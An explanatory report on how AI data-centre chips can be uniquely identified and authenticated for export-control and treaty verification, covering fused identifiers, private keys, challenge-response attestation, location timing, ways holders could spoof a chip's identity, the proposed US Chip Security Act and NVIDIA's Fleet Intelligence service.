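# Private keys and unique identifiers in AI chips: what makes a chip's identity hard to fake

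## What chip identity is for, and the ways it can be faked

AI chips are the data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. A chip's identity is whatever distinguishes it from every other chip of the same model. Chips of the same model look alike and do the same work, so they have to be told apart by a serial number on the housing, a number burned into the silicon, a secret stored inside, or small physical irregularities that no factory can avoid. A serial number is enough for a data-centre operator tracking its own stock. Identifying a chip is harder when the verifier (the party asking which chip this is) is a regulator or a foreign government, and the holder (the party that has the chip) has a reason to lie.

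### Who needs to know which chip is which

Export-control agencies have the most immediate use for chip identity. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, and smugglers get round the rule by selling through third countries. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*; an indictment from November 2025 alleged routes through Thailand and Malaysia. Agencies want to trace seized chips back to the buyer who let them go, and to check a licensed buyer's claim that all its chips are still in, for example, Kuala Lumpur. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that officials had no accurate and reliable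 way of learning where chips end up.

One proposed remedy is a chip registry. In the version IAPS describes, each entry holds a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the place where the chip is running. The identifier ties the entry to a physical chip. If the holder can pass off any chip as the one listed in an entry, the registry only records what people have claimed.

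States might also want to check on each other. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested that mechanisms built into chips could one day help enforce international agreements on large-scale AI training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise covers hardware that would show governments and auditors how companies develop AI models, and hardware that would help enforce rules or agreements. Any such scheme that limits or monitors computing power has to count chips, and the count will be wrong if one chip can pass for two. But an identity check can't reveal a chip that nobody has declared or found.

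### Naming a chip and proving that this is the one

An identifier names a chip, and authentication proves that a given chip is the one named. People often confuse the two, and most problems with chip identity come from having an identifier without authentication.

Every mobile phone, for example, has a globally unique number, the IMEI, which it sends in encrypted form when it joins a network. The network checks the number against a blocklist and rejects phones reported stolen. IAPS counts this as remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant party what it is and what state it is in. That classification seems generous, because encryption hides the number in transit but doesn't show that it belongs to the phone sending it. A thief who rewrote the number would pass the check.

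Closing that gap over a network takes some cryptography, and three ideas are enough for everything that follows.

A *hash* is a short value, often 256 bits, that a fixed public algorithm computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a sound modern algorithm, so comparing two hashes is in effect comparing the files. Hashing involves no secret, so anyone who knows a chip's serial number can hash it, and the hash proves no more than the serial number itself.

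A *key pair* consists of a private key, which is a secret and usually random number, and a public key that is easily computed from it. Someone who has only the public key has no practical way to work out the private key.

A *digital signature* combines the two. To sign a message *m*, a device computes the hash H(*m*) and then the signature *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns true only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message.

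A chip that contains a private key can prove its identity by signing a message, provided the verifier knows which public key belongs to that chip. A valid signature shows only that the private key signed the message at some point. It does not show when this happened, where the key was at the time, or whether a second device has a copy. As IAPS points out, the scheme assumes that the chip can keep its private key from adversaries.

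### The kinds of spoofing

*Spoofing* a chip's identity means getting a verifier to accept a false claim about which chip is present or answering. There are several ways to go about it:

- Relabelling: the holder peels the serial label off a registered chip, sells the chip, and sticks the label on another.
- Copying an identifier: a server in a restricted country reports the number of a chip that sits in a licensed data centre.
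- Replay: the holder records a chip's valid answer today and sends the recording next month, after the chip has gone.
- Relay: a machine in the approved building receives the verifier's question, passes it to the real chip across the border, and sends back the chip's answer.
- Showing a decoy: an inspector walks past a rack of dead or cheaper boards in the housings of the ones that left.
- Presenting one chip twice: inspectors count a chip at one site on Monday, and the holder trucks it to a second site in time for Wednesday's count.

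An identifier is not secret, so an impostor can copy it and pose as the chip. Requiring a signature stops this because the impostor lacks the chip's private key. A signature alone does not stop replay, since a recorded signature stays mathematically valid. To prevent replay, the verifier usually sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it never uses again. The chip must sign the nonce, so a signature recorded earlier fails the check.

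A relay also gets past the nonce, because the real chip signs the fresh number, but in a different place. The extra travel time can reveal the relay, but the delay is small. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a detour of 100 kilometres, roughly the distance from Gdańsk in Poland to Kaliningrad in Russia, adds about one millisecond to the round trip. IAPS estimated that leasing a private fibre between those two cities would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is little compared with the price of a large cluster of AI chips.

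Verifying a chip's location also depends on verifying its identity. Several proposals would locate chips by timing their replies to servers in known places. A quick reply shows that some device is near the server, but without proof of identity, that device could be an old laptop instead of the chip.

Unlike the other methods, presenting one chip twice may require no forgery. Each inspection can be accurate, but the total will still be wrong if the same chip is counted twice.

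### The adversary owns the chip

Most security hardware protects its owner against outsiders. The owner of a phone or a bank card wants the secret inside to stay there and will report the device if it goes missing. A controlled AI chip has to be protected against its holder, who keeps it on site for years and can open it, probe it, and destroy a few chips to learn how to defeat the rest. A holder who extracted the private key would willingly load it into another machine. CNAS noted that commercial versions of chip security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. An adversary here can be a company evading a regulation as well as a hostile power.

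Adversaries differ in what they will spend and in how much they mind getting caught. CNAS distinguished three contexts on this basis, and IAPS used the same grades to work out what protection each one calls for:

| Grade | Behaviour | Examples | Protection needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on attacks; very averse to discovery | US technology companies | Basic security measures | Domestic regulation |
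| Covertly adversarial | Will spend substantially; still wants to avoid discovery | International shell companies | Exceptionally secure software or hardware | Export controls on large international companies |
| Openly adversarial | Will spend very heavily; indifferent to discovery | Rogue states, intelligence agencies | Provably secure software or hardware | Harder export-control cases, treaty verification |

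The behaviour column matters most for identity. A seal that shows when somebody has opened a chip's housing (*tamper evidence*) deters people who fear discovery, provided that somebody inspects it. An openly adversarial holder will break the seal anyway, so only *tamper resistance*, which makes the interference itself difficult, is useful against them. CNAS concluded that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, with stronger protection making inspections less necessary later.

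Placing treaty verification in the openly adversarial row looks too simple. A state that wants an agreement to last, or at least wants the other side to keep to it, has a lot to lose from a broken seal. While that is true, it behaves like a covert adversary with a very large budget. It becomes openly adversarial around the time it decides to leave the agreement.

### What US law would require

The US bill most directly relevant to chip identity is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025 and followed a week later by a House counterpart. The original wording, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require chips for export to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create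 New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that these mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities in the chips, and noted that the bill also told the government to study further mechanisms, including a kill switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

A later and much fuller text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent abroad, one that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Location verification is now only one option. The definition covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism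 or a physical security mechanism", including:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

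"Attestation" here means a company's own assurance. In computer security, it means a statement that a device signs with a key held in its own hardware, which provides a very different kind of assurance. The text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which requires some way to tell the chips apart, but it doesn't mention private keys, serial numbers or any other identifier.

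The amendment also may not be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing ties a chip's operation to an approved area). Nor may it be read as directing the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the first clause as a prohibition, which overstates it, because the clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring such mechanisms. The hardware clause matters more for identity. If a timed location check has to work without new hardware, any private key behind it must either already be in the chip or be managed by software. Stronger protection could come later, because the amendment requires a further assessment within two years, covering resistance to tampering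 and the likely cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee version of the bill would require about ten extra full-time staff and $12 million in spending through 2031. The listed tasks include regulations, licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and writing reports, but not inspection visits, which suggests that companies would do most of the auditing.

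The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026, but was not law yet. The House had passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version already included the act, while Kasanmascheff described the Senate's chip provisions as a proposed amendment. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put the act in the final bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the text had changed little, but negotiators had yet to release the final package, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland described the requirement as location tracking or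 inventory monitoring, which fits the June wording. Days earlier, Nvidia had announced that neocloud customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the US must adopt its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. Its industry group had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

### Frequent remote checks and rare visits

A timed reply over the internet and an on-site audit require quite different things from a chip, though a law that accepts either one treats them as substitutes. This report tests the claim that real-time updates over the internet need a private key protected in hardware, while rare physical inspections may not.

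A remote verifier receives only numbers, over a connection that the chip's holder controls. If the holder can read a number, it can send that number from any machine. The chip must therefore contain a secret that it can use but the holder cannot read. How well this secret must be protected depends on how capable the adversary is.

A chip's identity is harder to fake when an inspector visits in person, because the holder has to fake an object rather than a message. The inspector can also count every board in the building on the same day or leave a seal behind. But nobody is watching between visits, when the holder could swap a chip for another of the same model. An inspector who returns after a year and finds a chip in the same slot with the same label has to decide whether it is the same chip. A swap might not matter under an agreement that only limits how many chips a site may have, but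 it matters a great deal to an agency trying to find out which buyer is supplying smugglers.

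## Serial numbers and identifiers burned into the silicon

A data-centre GPU usually has several identifiers: a sticker on the board, a serial number that software can report, and in most cases a number that the factory burned into the silicon. Some are much harder to alter than others, but none is secret and all are easy to copy.

### What a registry needs from an identifier

Proposals for a chip registry rely on every chip having an identifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes tracking each advanced chip by its identifier from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that manufacturers add a physical identifier during production, but leaves open how to do this cheaply without harming the chip.

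A good identifier for this purpose has five properties:

- It is unique, so that no two chips share it.
- It is permanent, and survives repairs, software updates and resale.
- It is hard to remove. Ideally, removing it would break the chip or at least leave visible damage.
- It is hard to forge, so that nobody can pass off another device under the same number.
- Software can read it, because an operator with 50,000 chips can't send someone round the racks with a torch every week.

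*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a scheme in which a chip runs only with a valid licence. If chips have no identifier, or one that is easy to change, a single licence will work on thousands of them. The paper's remedy for a chip without an identifier is to generate a random number and store it in the chip's secure memory. The owner, who is best placed to misuse the identifier, must still be able to read it to request a licence.

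### Labels and reported serial numbers

A guide from NVIDIA (2023) shows that the identifying sticker on an H100, one of its data-centre GPUs, is near the bracket that holds the card in place. The sticker has a barcode and is useful for stocktaking, but it can be peeled off once heat softens the glue.

Prosecutors say that smugglers took advantage of this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the March 2026 indictment mentioned earlier, over servers containing AI chips. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment describes how one defendant and a broker prepared for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. They allegedly unboxed non-working replicas of the servers, used a hair dryer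 to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, surveillance cameras filmed the work. The stickers were for servers rather than individual chips, but a GPU's sticker would come off the same way.

Manufacturers also mark the chip's package, the hard casing around the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering describes a two-dimensional barcode that the factory scribes on the package in the final packaging step and links to the chip's manufacturing history. But people do grind off package markings and apply new ones. IEEE-USA InSight mentions a Florida firm that sold the US Defense Department more than $15 million worth of re-marked chips.

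Software offers a more convenient way to read a serial number. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, lets an administrator select a GPU by its board serial number or by its UUID, a long identifier meant to be unique. The serial number belongs to the board, so a processor moved to another board gets a new serial number. Manufacturers commonly keep such numbers in a small rewritable memory, which a holder with the right tools can change but usually doesn't need to. The number passes from the board through firmware and a driver to a program that prints it, all on a computer the holder controls, so the holder can change the printed text in a few minutes.

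### The number in the fuses

The identifier that is hardest to alter is the *electronic chip ID*, or ECID. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, each containing many copies of the same circuit, called dies. An ECID holds the production lot, the wafer number, the die's x and y position on the wafer and the test program used, according to Melvin Lee Wei Heng of Onto Innovation, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. Factories normally write the ECID during wafer testing, when the test machine's position identifies the die. Once the wafer is cut up, nobody can tell by looking where each die came from.

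The ECID goes into one-time programmable memory, usually a row of electronic fuses. An intact fuse is a thin conducting strip and typically stands for 0. To write a 1, the test machine drives a strong current through the strip, which displaces material and leaves a gap or a spot of high resistance. Current through the same wires can't put the material back. Some chips instead use antifuses, in which a high voltage permanently punctures an insulating film.

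Even if a blown fuse can't be restored, a counterfeiter may still be able to change the number by turning 0s into 1s, according to a Microwave Journal article that argues for a different technique. A chip numbered 0100 could become 0110 or 1111, but never 0010. With random 64-bit numbers, each position has a one-in-four chance of blocking the change because the chip has a 1 where the target has a 0. The chance of reaching one particular target is therefore (3/4)^64, or about one in a hundred million. But a counterfeiter who would accept any of 10 million registered numbers could probably find a convertible chip among a few dozen. Designers can prevent this by adding a fuse that locks the others, or by storing every bit next to its opposite so that an extra blown fuse spoils the pattern.

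The same article describes a simpler attack, in which someone obtains chips that have no number yet and gives them the number of a genuine one. To do this with a leading AI processor, they would have to get unprogrammed dies out of the factory, so defending against it mostly means controlling insiders.

Freely rewriting the fuses in a finished chip is much harder. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, an attacker would have to remove the package with acid or by milling, rebuild the fuse circuit with a focused ion beam, and package the chip again. A laboratory could then look for signs of repackaging, although Cankaya found no published demonstration that acid residues would reveal this kind of tampering. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) is more pessimistic and calls identification by ECID "susceptible to tampering". For AI chips,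 the cost of the attack matters more than whether it is possible. A smuggler who can report a false number for free has little reason to pay for ion-beam work on thousands of processors, each worth tens of thousands of dollars.

ECIDs may also not be permanent. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the memories used for them are becoming unreliable as transistors shrink, and that this is one reason designers are turning to identifiers derived from manufacturing variations.

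### Reading an ECID, and what the standard requires

Engineers read an ECID through the chip's test access port, often called JTAG. The port has four dedicated pins and an optional fifth, according to ASSET InterTech, which sells test tools. The reading tool sends clock pulses on one pin and steers the port's control logic with another. It sends the code for the ECIDCODE instruction through a third pin to select the register containing the identifier, and the bits come out of the fourth, one per clock pulse. The chip needs power, but nobody has to open the package. IEEE-USA InSight put the price of a suitable tool at under $250.

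The 2013 edition of the standard IEEE 1149.1 added an ECIDCODE instruction and an ECID register, both optional, so a chip can comply with the standard and have no ECID (IEEE, 2013). Cankaya writes that this edition defines the ECID, and treats the standard's age as a reason to expect fused identifiers in all chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most leading AI processors, but the standard does not require them. The standard's older identification register contains a manufacturer code, a part number and a version, which are the same for every chip of a given model and version. IEEE moved the 2013 edition to inactive status in March 2024, an administrative step for standards that have gone ten years without revision, and has authorised work on a new edition.

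Adoption of the 2013 edition was also slower than its supporters had hoped. C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group and runs a company that sells test technology, told IEEE-USA InSight that most digital chips could be expected to have an ECID with speed and temperature grades within five years of the standard gaining a foothold. ASSET InterTech later said the new features were only starting to reach the market. SC Magazine called the use of ECIDs "far from universal", though they had caught on in complex chips such as processors. AI chips very probably contain fused identifiers, but each manufacturer may have its own format and way of reading them. An inspectorate would need the manufacturer's documentation, and possibly its permission if the test port is locked.

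Here is how the four kinds of identifier compare:

| Identifier | Unique | Permanent | Hard to remove | Hard to forge | Readable by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the board | Yes, as issued | No | No | No | No |
| Code scribed on the package | Yes, as issued | Mostly | Somewhat; grinding can leave traces | No | No, needs a camera |
| Serial number in rewritable memory | Yes, as issued | No | No | No | Yes |
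| ECID in fuses | Yes, as issued | Yes, if the remaining fuses are locked | Yes, without damaging the chip | Yes on a finished chip; no in a message | Yes, through the test port or the manufacturer's software |

AI processors increasingly combine several dies in one package, and each die may have its own ECID. A registry would have to record which dies belong together, or a holder could count two dies from one processor as two processors.

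### Why a unique number can still be copied

An ECID is unique because two dies can't occupy the same place on the same wafer. A manufacturer could also give each chip a random number, chosen from a range large enough to make matches unlikely. Among *n* chips there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and two random *b*-bit numbers match with probability 1/2^*b*. For 10 million chips with 64-bit numbers, that makes 5 × 10¹³ pairs and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible numbers, so the chance of even one match is about 3 in a million. With 32-bit numbers, the same chips would produce more than 11,000 matching pairs.

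These odds apply only to accidental matches, because they assume that each number is drawn independently at random. Someone faking a chip's identity can copy an existing number, and chip identifiers appear on labels and packing lists, in maintenance logs and in support emails. A longer number doesn't prevent this, because a computer can copy 256 bits as easily as 64.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a design in which a chip measures tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits and hashes the results into a 256-bit identifier. Nobody could build a second chip that produces the same measurements, but the identifier itself can be copied once it leaves the chip. A dishonest test facility could read it during the chip's initial registration and use it to register a counterfeit. The design therefore prevents any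 identifier from being registered twice and keeps the chip inside a security module throughout the process.

Numbers that follow a pattern can also be guessed. The owner of board 1,000,041 can assume that board 1,000,042 exists. ECIDs have the same weakness because they follow the layout of the wafer. A production lot usually has 25 wafers, and each wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI dies. Someone who reads one chip's ECID can therefore list about 1,500 numbers from the same lot, many of which will belong to working chips. They could then claim to own chips they have never seen. Random 64-bit numbers prevent such guessing. With 10 million chips registered, a guess would match a real one about once in 1.8 trillion tries.

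### The handset and the SIM card

Mobile phones are a useful comparison because they have both an identifier with no secret behind it and an identity backed by a secret. The first is the IMEI, a 15-digit number that the phone simply reports to the network. Eight digits identify the model, six identify the individual handset, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. Anyone can calculate a correct check digit, so it doesn't protect against forgery.

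The SIM card, by contrast, contains a secret key, and the mobile operator keeps a copy. When the phone connects, the operator sends a nonce, which the SIM combines with the key to calculate a reply. The operator does the same calculation and compares the results, so the key never crosses the network. An AI chip would more likely use the key pairs described earlier, so that the verifier doesn't need a copy of the secret.

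If the same IMEI appears in Leeds and Lagos at the same moment, a network operator can tell that something is wrong, but not which phone is the original. A chip registry could look for duplicates in the same way. It would catch careless copying but miss the case that matters most for export controls. The real chip could be in a data centre abroad, never contacting the registry, while a cheap server in the home country reports the chip's number every hour. The registry would then show only one chip with that number, in the right place and reporting on schedule.

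The SIM comparison is limited because a SIM authenticates a subscription, and its owner can move it to another phone. If an AI chip's key were in a separate component on the board, a smuggler could leave that component behind and ship the processor, so the key has to be in the same piece of silicon that does the computing.

### With the chip in hand, and over the internet

An inspector with physical access to a chip can read its ECID with their own equipment. Unless somebody has rebuilt the fuses or taken blank dies from the factory, the chip's ECID is the one the factory wrote, and the manufacturer's records can link it to a particular chip. But the inspector needs to be sure that the number they read comes from the chip. On an assembled board, they would normally connect to test pins, and a cheap microcontroller hidden behind those pins could output any number the chip's holder chose.

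A verifier who receives a chip's ECID over the internet learns only that the sender knows it. The fuses protect only the number inside the chip, so the copy in the message is no better evidence of the chip's identity than a number typed in by hand.

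## Remote identity checks and why they need a private key

Suppose a regulator requires every buyer of exported AI chips to have each chip report its identifier once a day. A cloud company in Penang installs 1,000 chips, and for a week each one sends a message with its burned-in number, its firmware version and the date. The company saves copies of the messages, sells the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, and sets up an ordinary desktop computer to send the same 1,000 messages every morning with a new date. As long as that computer keeps running, the regulator's records will show no sign of the sale.

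Encrypting the connection doesn't stop a cheating company, because it owns one of the two computers. The company can replace any message before its software encrypts it, so the regulator gets a false report over a secure connection. A password for the reporting software doesn't help either, because the software has to store it on the machine, and the company's administrators can copy it to the desktop computer.

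Requiring approved reporting software doesn't work by itself either, because a remote verifier can't tell an honest program from a doctored one that sends the same bytes. Some part of the exchange has to be outside the holder's control, and the chip is the only thing in the holder's building that could be.

### Challenge and response

The way out is to ask a question that nobody could have prepared for and that only the chip can answer. Engineers call this challenge and response. Real systems differ in the details, but a sound check on an AI chip would go roughly like this:

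1. The verifier generates a random 128-bit nonce, notes the time, and sends the nonce to the holder's server along with the identifier of the chip it wants to check.
2. The server passes the nonce to the chip.
3. The chip's root of trust (the small circuit and fixed code that hold the private key) collects four values: the nonce, the chip's identifier, a measurement of the firmware, and a counter that can only go up. The measurement is a hash of the code the chip loaded when it started.
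4. The root of trust hashes the four values together and signs the result: *s* = Sign(private key, H(nonce ‖ identifier ‖ measurement ‖ counter)), where ‖ means "followed by".
5. The server sends the four values and the signature back.
6. The verifier looks up the chip's certificate, which ties a public key to that identifier, and uses the key to check the signature. It then checks freshness: the nonce must be the one it has just sent, and the reply must arrive before a deadline. Finally, it compares the measurement with the hashes of approved firmware and confirms that the counter has gone up since last time.

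The holder's server handles every message in this exchange, but it can't change any of the four values undetected, because changing even one bit means the signature no longer matches. It can still refuse to pass the nonce on.

The check includes a firmware measurement because altered firmware might let the holder use a genuine chip to sign whatever they liked. The measurement is useful only if the code that takes it runs first and the holder can't replace that code. The nonce already prevents replay, but the counter can help expose a copied key. If a chip reports a counter of 5,210 in one answer and 4,870 in the next, either two devices are using the same key or somebody has tampered with the chip's memory. The counter won't expose a copied key if the cheat keeps the two devices' counters synchronized.

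The nonce makes the Penang company's recordings useless. Hourly checks over five years produce 24 × 365 × 5 = 43,800 answers, and the company could record them all. But a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that the next one matches any already used is about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁴. A 16-bit nonce would have only 65,536 possible values, and the same recordings would contain the right answer to nearly half of all new checks.

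A nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the verifier used the date and hour, no value would repeat, but the holder could collect the chip's answers to future values before selling the chip. A chip that signs ten times a second could sign five years of hourly values in 73 minutes. The holder can also collect answers in advance if its own software chooses the nonce.

A strict deadline will also cause some genuine chips to fail the check when responses are slow. Intel runs a service that checks evidence from GPUs with the help of a similar service at NVIDIA, and Intel warns that a nonce may expire if NVIDIA's service responds slowly.

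A nonce can't prove a chip's identity without a private key. Suppose the chip returned a plain hash of the nonce and its identifier. The answer would change every time, so replaying a recorded one would fail, but the desktop computer in Penang could still compute the right answer. The answer has to depend on a secret, which in practice means a private key, although some researchers hope to use physical differences between chips instead.

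### What a valid signature leaves open

A fresh, valid signature shows that something with the chip's private key signed the nonce within the last few seconds. If the key has never left the chip, the chip itself produced the signature. The signature doesn't show who is using the chip, where the chip is, or what route the nonce and signature took.

A chip in Johor can pass every identity check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet to train a model. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, quotes Senator Tim Scott on reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. New Commerce Department rules on remote access have been in force since 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Enforcing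 them requires finding out who the cloud companies' customers are, which a chip's signature does not show.

Adding a GPS position to the message a chip signs would not prove where the chip is, because fake satellite signals could lead it to put a genuine signature on a false position. IAPS cites researchers who built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Real satellite signals also rarely reach the inside of a data centre.

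Relaying is the hardest of these problems because the attacker doesn't have to break anything. If a small server at the Penang company's registered address forwards each nonce to the chip in Shenzhen and returns the signed answer, the identifier, firmware measurement and counter are all correct. Each exchange takes a few kilobytes, so a cheap connection could serve thousands of chips. Only the extra travel time reveals the relay, so a longer key or nonce would make no difference.

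### Timing the reply

The speed of signals in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, also limits how far away the chip can be. If the verifier sends the nonce from a server in a known place (a *landmark*) and the answer comes back after *t* milliseconds, then

maximum distance = (*t* / 2) × 200 km.

A 10 ms round trip is 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. It may be much closer, because congestion, indirect routes and the time the chip spends computing its signature all delay the reply.

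Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the distance bound, so if signing takes 20 ms, the verifier can only place the chip within 2,000 km, even if it is in the next room. Designers can avoid this by timing a few quick exchanges first and having the chip sign a record of them afterwards. The quick replies then have to depend on a secret that the chip fixed beforehand, because otherwise an accomplice near the landmark could send them in its place.

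With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the number of nearby landmarks.

Internet delay is a poor measure of distance, though. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Replies between Seoul and Shanghai take about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula above, a 356 ms reply puts the chip within 35,600 km of the landmark, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth, because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

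A slow reply therefore doesn't prove where the chip is, because the chip could be across a border or in the next town behind a congested router.

Holders can exploit this by delaying replies on purpose. Delays can mislead a verifier that is trying to estimate where the chip is. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delay moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going unnoticed. If the verifier instead accepts only replies that arrive within a fixed time limit, a delay can only hurt the holder, so IAPS recommends this method. A landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao, about 600 km away, only if the reply arrives in under 6 ms. Ruling out Pyongyang would take a reply in under 2 ms.

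A hard limit is often enough for export enforcement, because an agency mainly wants to know that a chip is outside restricted territory. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Regions far from China and Russia, such as South America, would need only a few landmarks each, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need one for each large city or subregion.

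Holders can also speed up replies. A private fibre line can defeat methods that rely on ordinary internet delays, though it can't exceed the hard limit set by the speed of light in fibre. Academic work on the subject mostly assumes that nobody has such a line, which IAPS rightly finds doubtful for anyone with money. Radio does exceed the fibre limit, since radio waves travel at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that figure instead, which raises the bound for a 10 ms reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km. More honest chips would then fail the check. From trials with real network data, IAPS guessed that this could happen in more than half of cases.

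Landmarks are servers, so an attacker can break into them. According to IAPS, Jiang and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who controls a third of the landmarks can shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give the most precise readings there, but they would also be the easiest for the Chinese military to reach.

All these bounds apply to whatever device holds the key. Suppose the Penang company extracts a chip's private key and loads it into a mini-PC at its registered address. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the reply arrives in a millisecond. The verifier correctly concludes that the key is within 100 km, but the chip is in Shenzhen. Timed checks make relays difficult but don't protect against copied keys, so they give a chip's holder more reason to extract the key. IAPS concentrates on measuring location and leaves most of the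 cryptographic questions to future research.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built a system of this general kind, location-verification software, and demonstrated it privately. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, which carried the story, the software would be an optional update and would use security features built into NVIDIA's GPUs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* added that it would time communication with NVIDIA's servers, much as IAPS had proposed. Publicly, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, NVIDIA described a service for monitoring "health, integrity, and inventory" but did not confirm that it could locate anything. NVIDIA also stressed that the service was optional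 and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. A customer installs a program called the agent on each server, and the agent sends data about the server's GPUs to NVIDIA. Only a minority of that data is good evidence of a GPU's identity.

Most of what the agent collects is ordinary monitoring data: temperatures, power use, errors, and an inventory of the hardware. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows these readings passing from the GPU to the agent through a driver and two more layers of software, all on the customer's own server. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the agent logs in with a token the customer generates and stores the resulting credentials on the same server. This is essentially the Penang design. The agent's source code is public so that customers can see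 what it collects, and a competent programmer could write a version that reports GPUs as present months after they left the building.

The integrity check is much stronger. NVIDIA explains that the agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs. The agent then sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds each new version of the GPU's start-up firmware. The check runs once a day or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the attestation service, the results come as signed tokens, so other software can confirm that they came from NVIDIA.

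NVIDIA says the evidence is signed with "on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust". More precisely, a private key in the GPU signs it, and the certificate lets the service trace the matching public key back to NVIDIA. The agent stores an address for obtaining nonces from NVIDIA, so the customer presumably doesn't choose them. As long as the key stays in the GPU, passing the daily check is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with that key has power and can communicate with NVIDIA's service.

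But the integrity check covers only two of the three generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs that Fleet Intelligence supports. Signed evidence is available for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, but not for Blackwell's predecessor, Hopper, which includes the H100. *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's setup guide for the agent, confirms that Hopper GPUs get the service without attestation. For an H100, NVIDIA has only what the software on the customer's server reports.

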